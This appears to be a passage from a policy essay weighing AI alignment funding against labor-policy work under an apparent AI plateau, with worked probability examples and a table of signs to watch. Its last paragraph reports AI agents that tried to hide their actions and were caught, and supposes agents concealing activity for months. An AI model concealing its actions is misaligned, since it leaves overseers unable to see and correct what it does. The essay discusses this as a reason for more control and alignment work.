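In the worked example, suppose AI progress has visibly stalled and a funder at first gives an 80 percent chance that the stall will last. B then looks better, with a value of 3 against A's 2. But if a quarter of stalls that look permanent later give way to superintelligence, the chance of a lasting plateau is only 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. That raises A's value to 4 and makes it the better choice again.

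A long stall would also leave more time for A's work, so the funder needn't do all of it at once. During an apparent plateau, it would probably be sensible to keep a smaller alignment field going, with experienced people who could train others quickly, rather than close the field or keep funding it at the same level.

The opposite objection is that labor policy can wait, because if AI takes a decade or more to spread, governments can see how many people lose work before responding. This is a good argument against setting up an enormous compensation program now. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected.

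But some steps lose much of their value if governments wait. Nobody can go back later and collect detailed data on how firms used AI in 2026. Young people who miss a first job can't easily make up the experience, and unions get better terms before the employer installs the system. Pilot programs also take years to produce results. Tawil recommends starting with better data and with trials of wage insurance and short training courses, arguing that people in all three camps could accept them. That seems right, because these steps cost little if displacement stays small, and governments can expand them if it doesn't.

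Government departments, unions and many academic economists also already work on employment, and US unemployment benefits alone cost tens of billions of dollars a year. A million dollars from an AI safety donor would add very little. By the same logic as with project A's existing $6 million, this is a reason for the AI safety field not to take on labor policy in general.

It is a weaker reason to ignore the parts of the problem those institutions can't handle alone. Labor economists rarely have records of how firms use AI agents, and employment officials may not know which tasks current models can do. People who already test models or work with developers could help a great deal with both, and a few dozen of them might be enough.

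### Signs that should shift effort

Tawil suggests tracking how capable and reliable AI is at real work, how much the earliest adopters use it, and whether it assists workers or replaces them. The first is the most directly relevant to whether a plateau has begun.

| What to watch | Evidence for a plateau | Evidence against one |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on complete, unfamiliar projects | The best scores stay flat for two years despite heavy spending | Scores keep rising |
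| AI's part in AI research | Its contribution stops growing | Developers give it whole research programs |
| Learning on the job | Systems still rely on written notes | Systems lastingly learn how a particular firm works |
| Open-weight models | They catch up and stay level | The leading companies pull further ahead |

Test scores that stop rising near 100 percent show only that the test has become too easy, not that AI capabilities have stalled. A crash in AI share prices is weak evidence of a stall, since investors can lose confidence while the technology keeps improving.

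Even strong evidence should usually shift effort gradually. Suppose a funder gives a plateau a 10 percent chance, and scores on hard tests then stay flat for two years. If flat scores would occur 90 percent of the time in a plateau and 10 percent otherwise, the funder should raise the chance of a plateau to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50 percent. In the split calculated earlier, this increase moves only $1 million of the $10 million from A to B.

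Other signs should also change priorities during a plateau. If the shortfall in young workers' employment spread to people in their thirties, or if pay in exposed occupations began to fall, income support would become more urgent. Tawil warns that figures on junior hiring are noisy, so one bad quarter shouldn't count for much. If leading developers kept charging high prices for models no better than their rivals', competition authorities would have more reason to act. If agencies began letting models cut off benefits or remove voters from the rolls without a named official's approval, limiting government use of these models should be the first priority, even if employment looked healthy.

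Priorities also depend on how people discover AI failures. Kapoor and Narayanan find the incidents of 2026 somewhat reassuring because the agents hid their actions badly and people caught them before they did serious harm. If investigators found that agents had concealed their activity for months, control and alignment would both deserve more effort, even if models had not become more capable.
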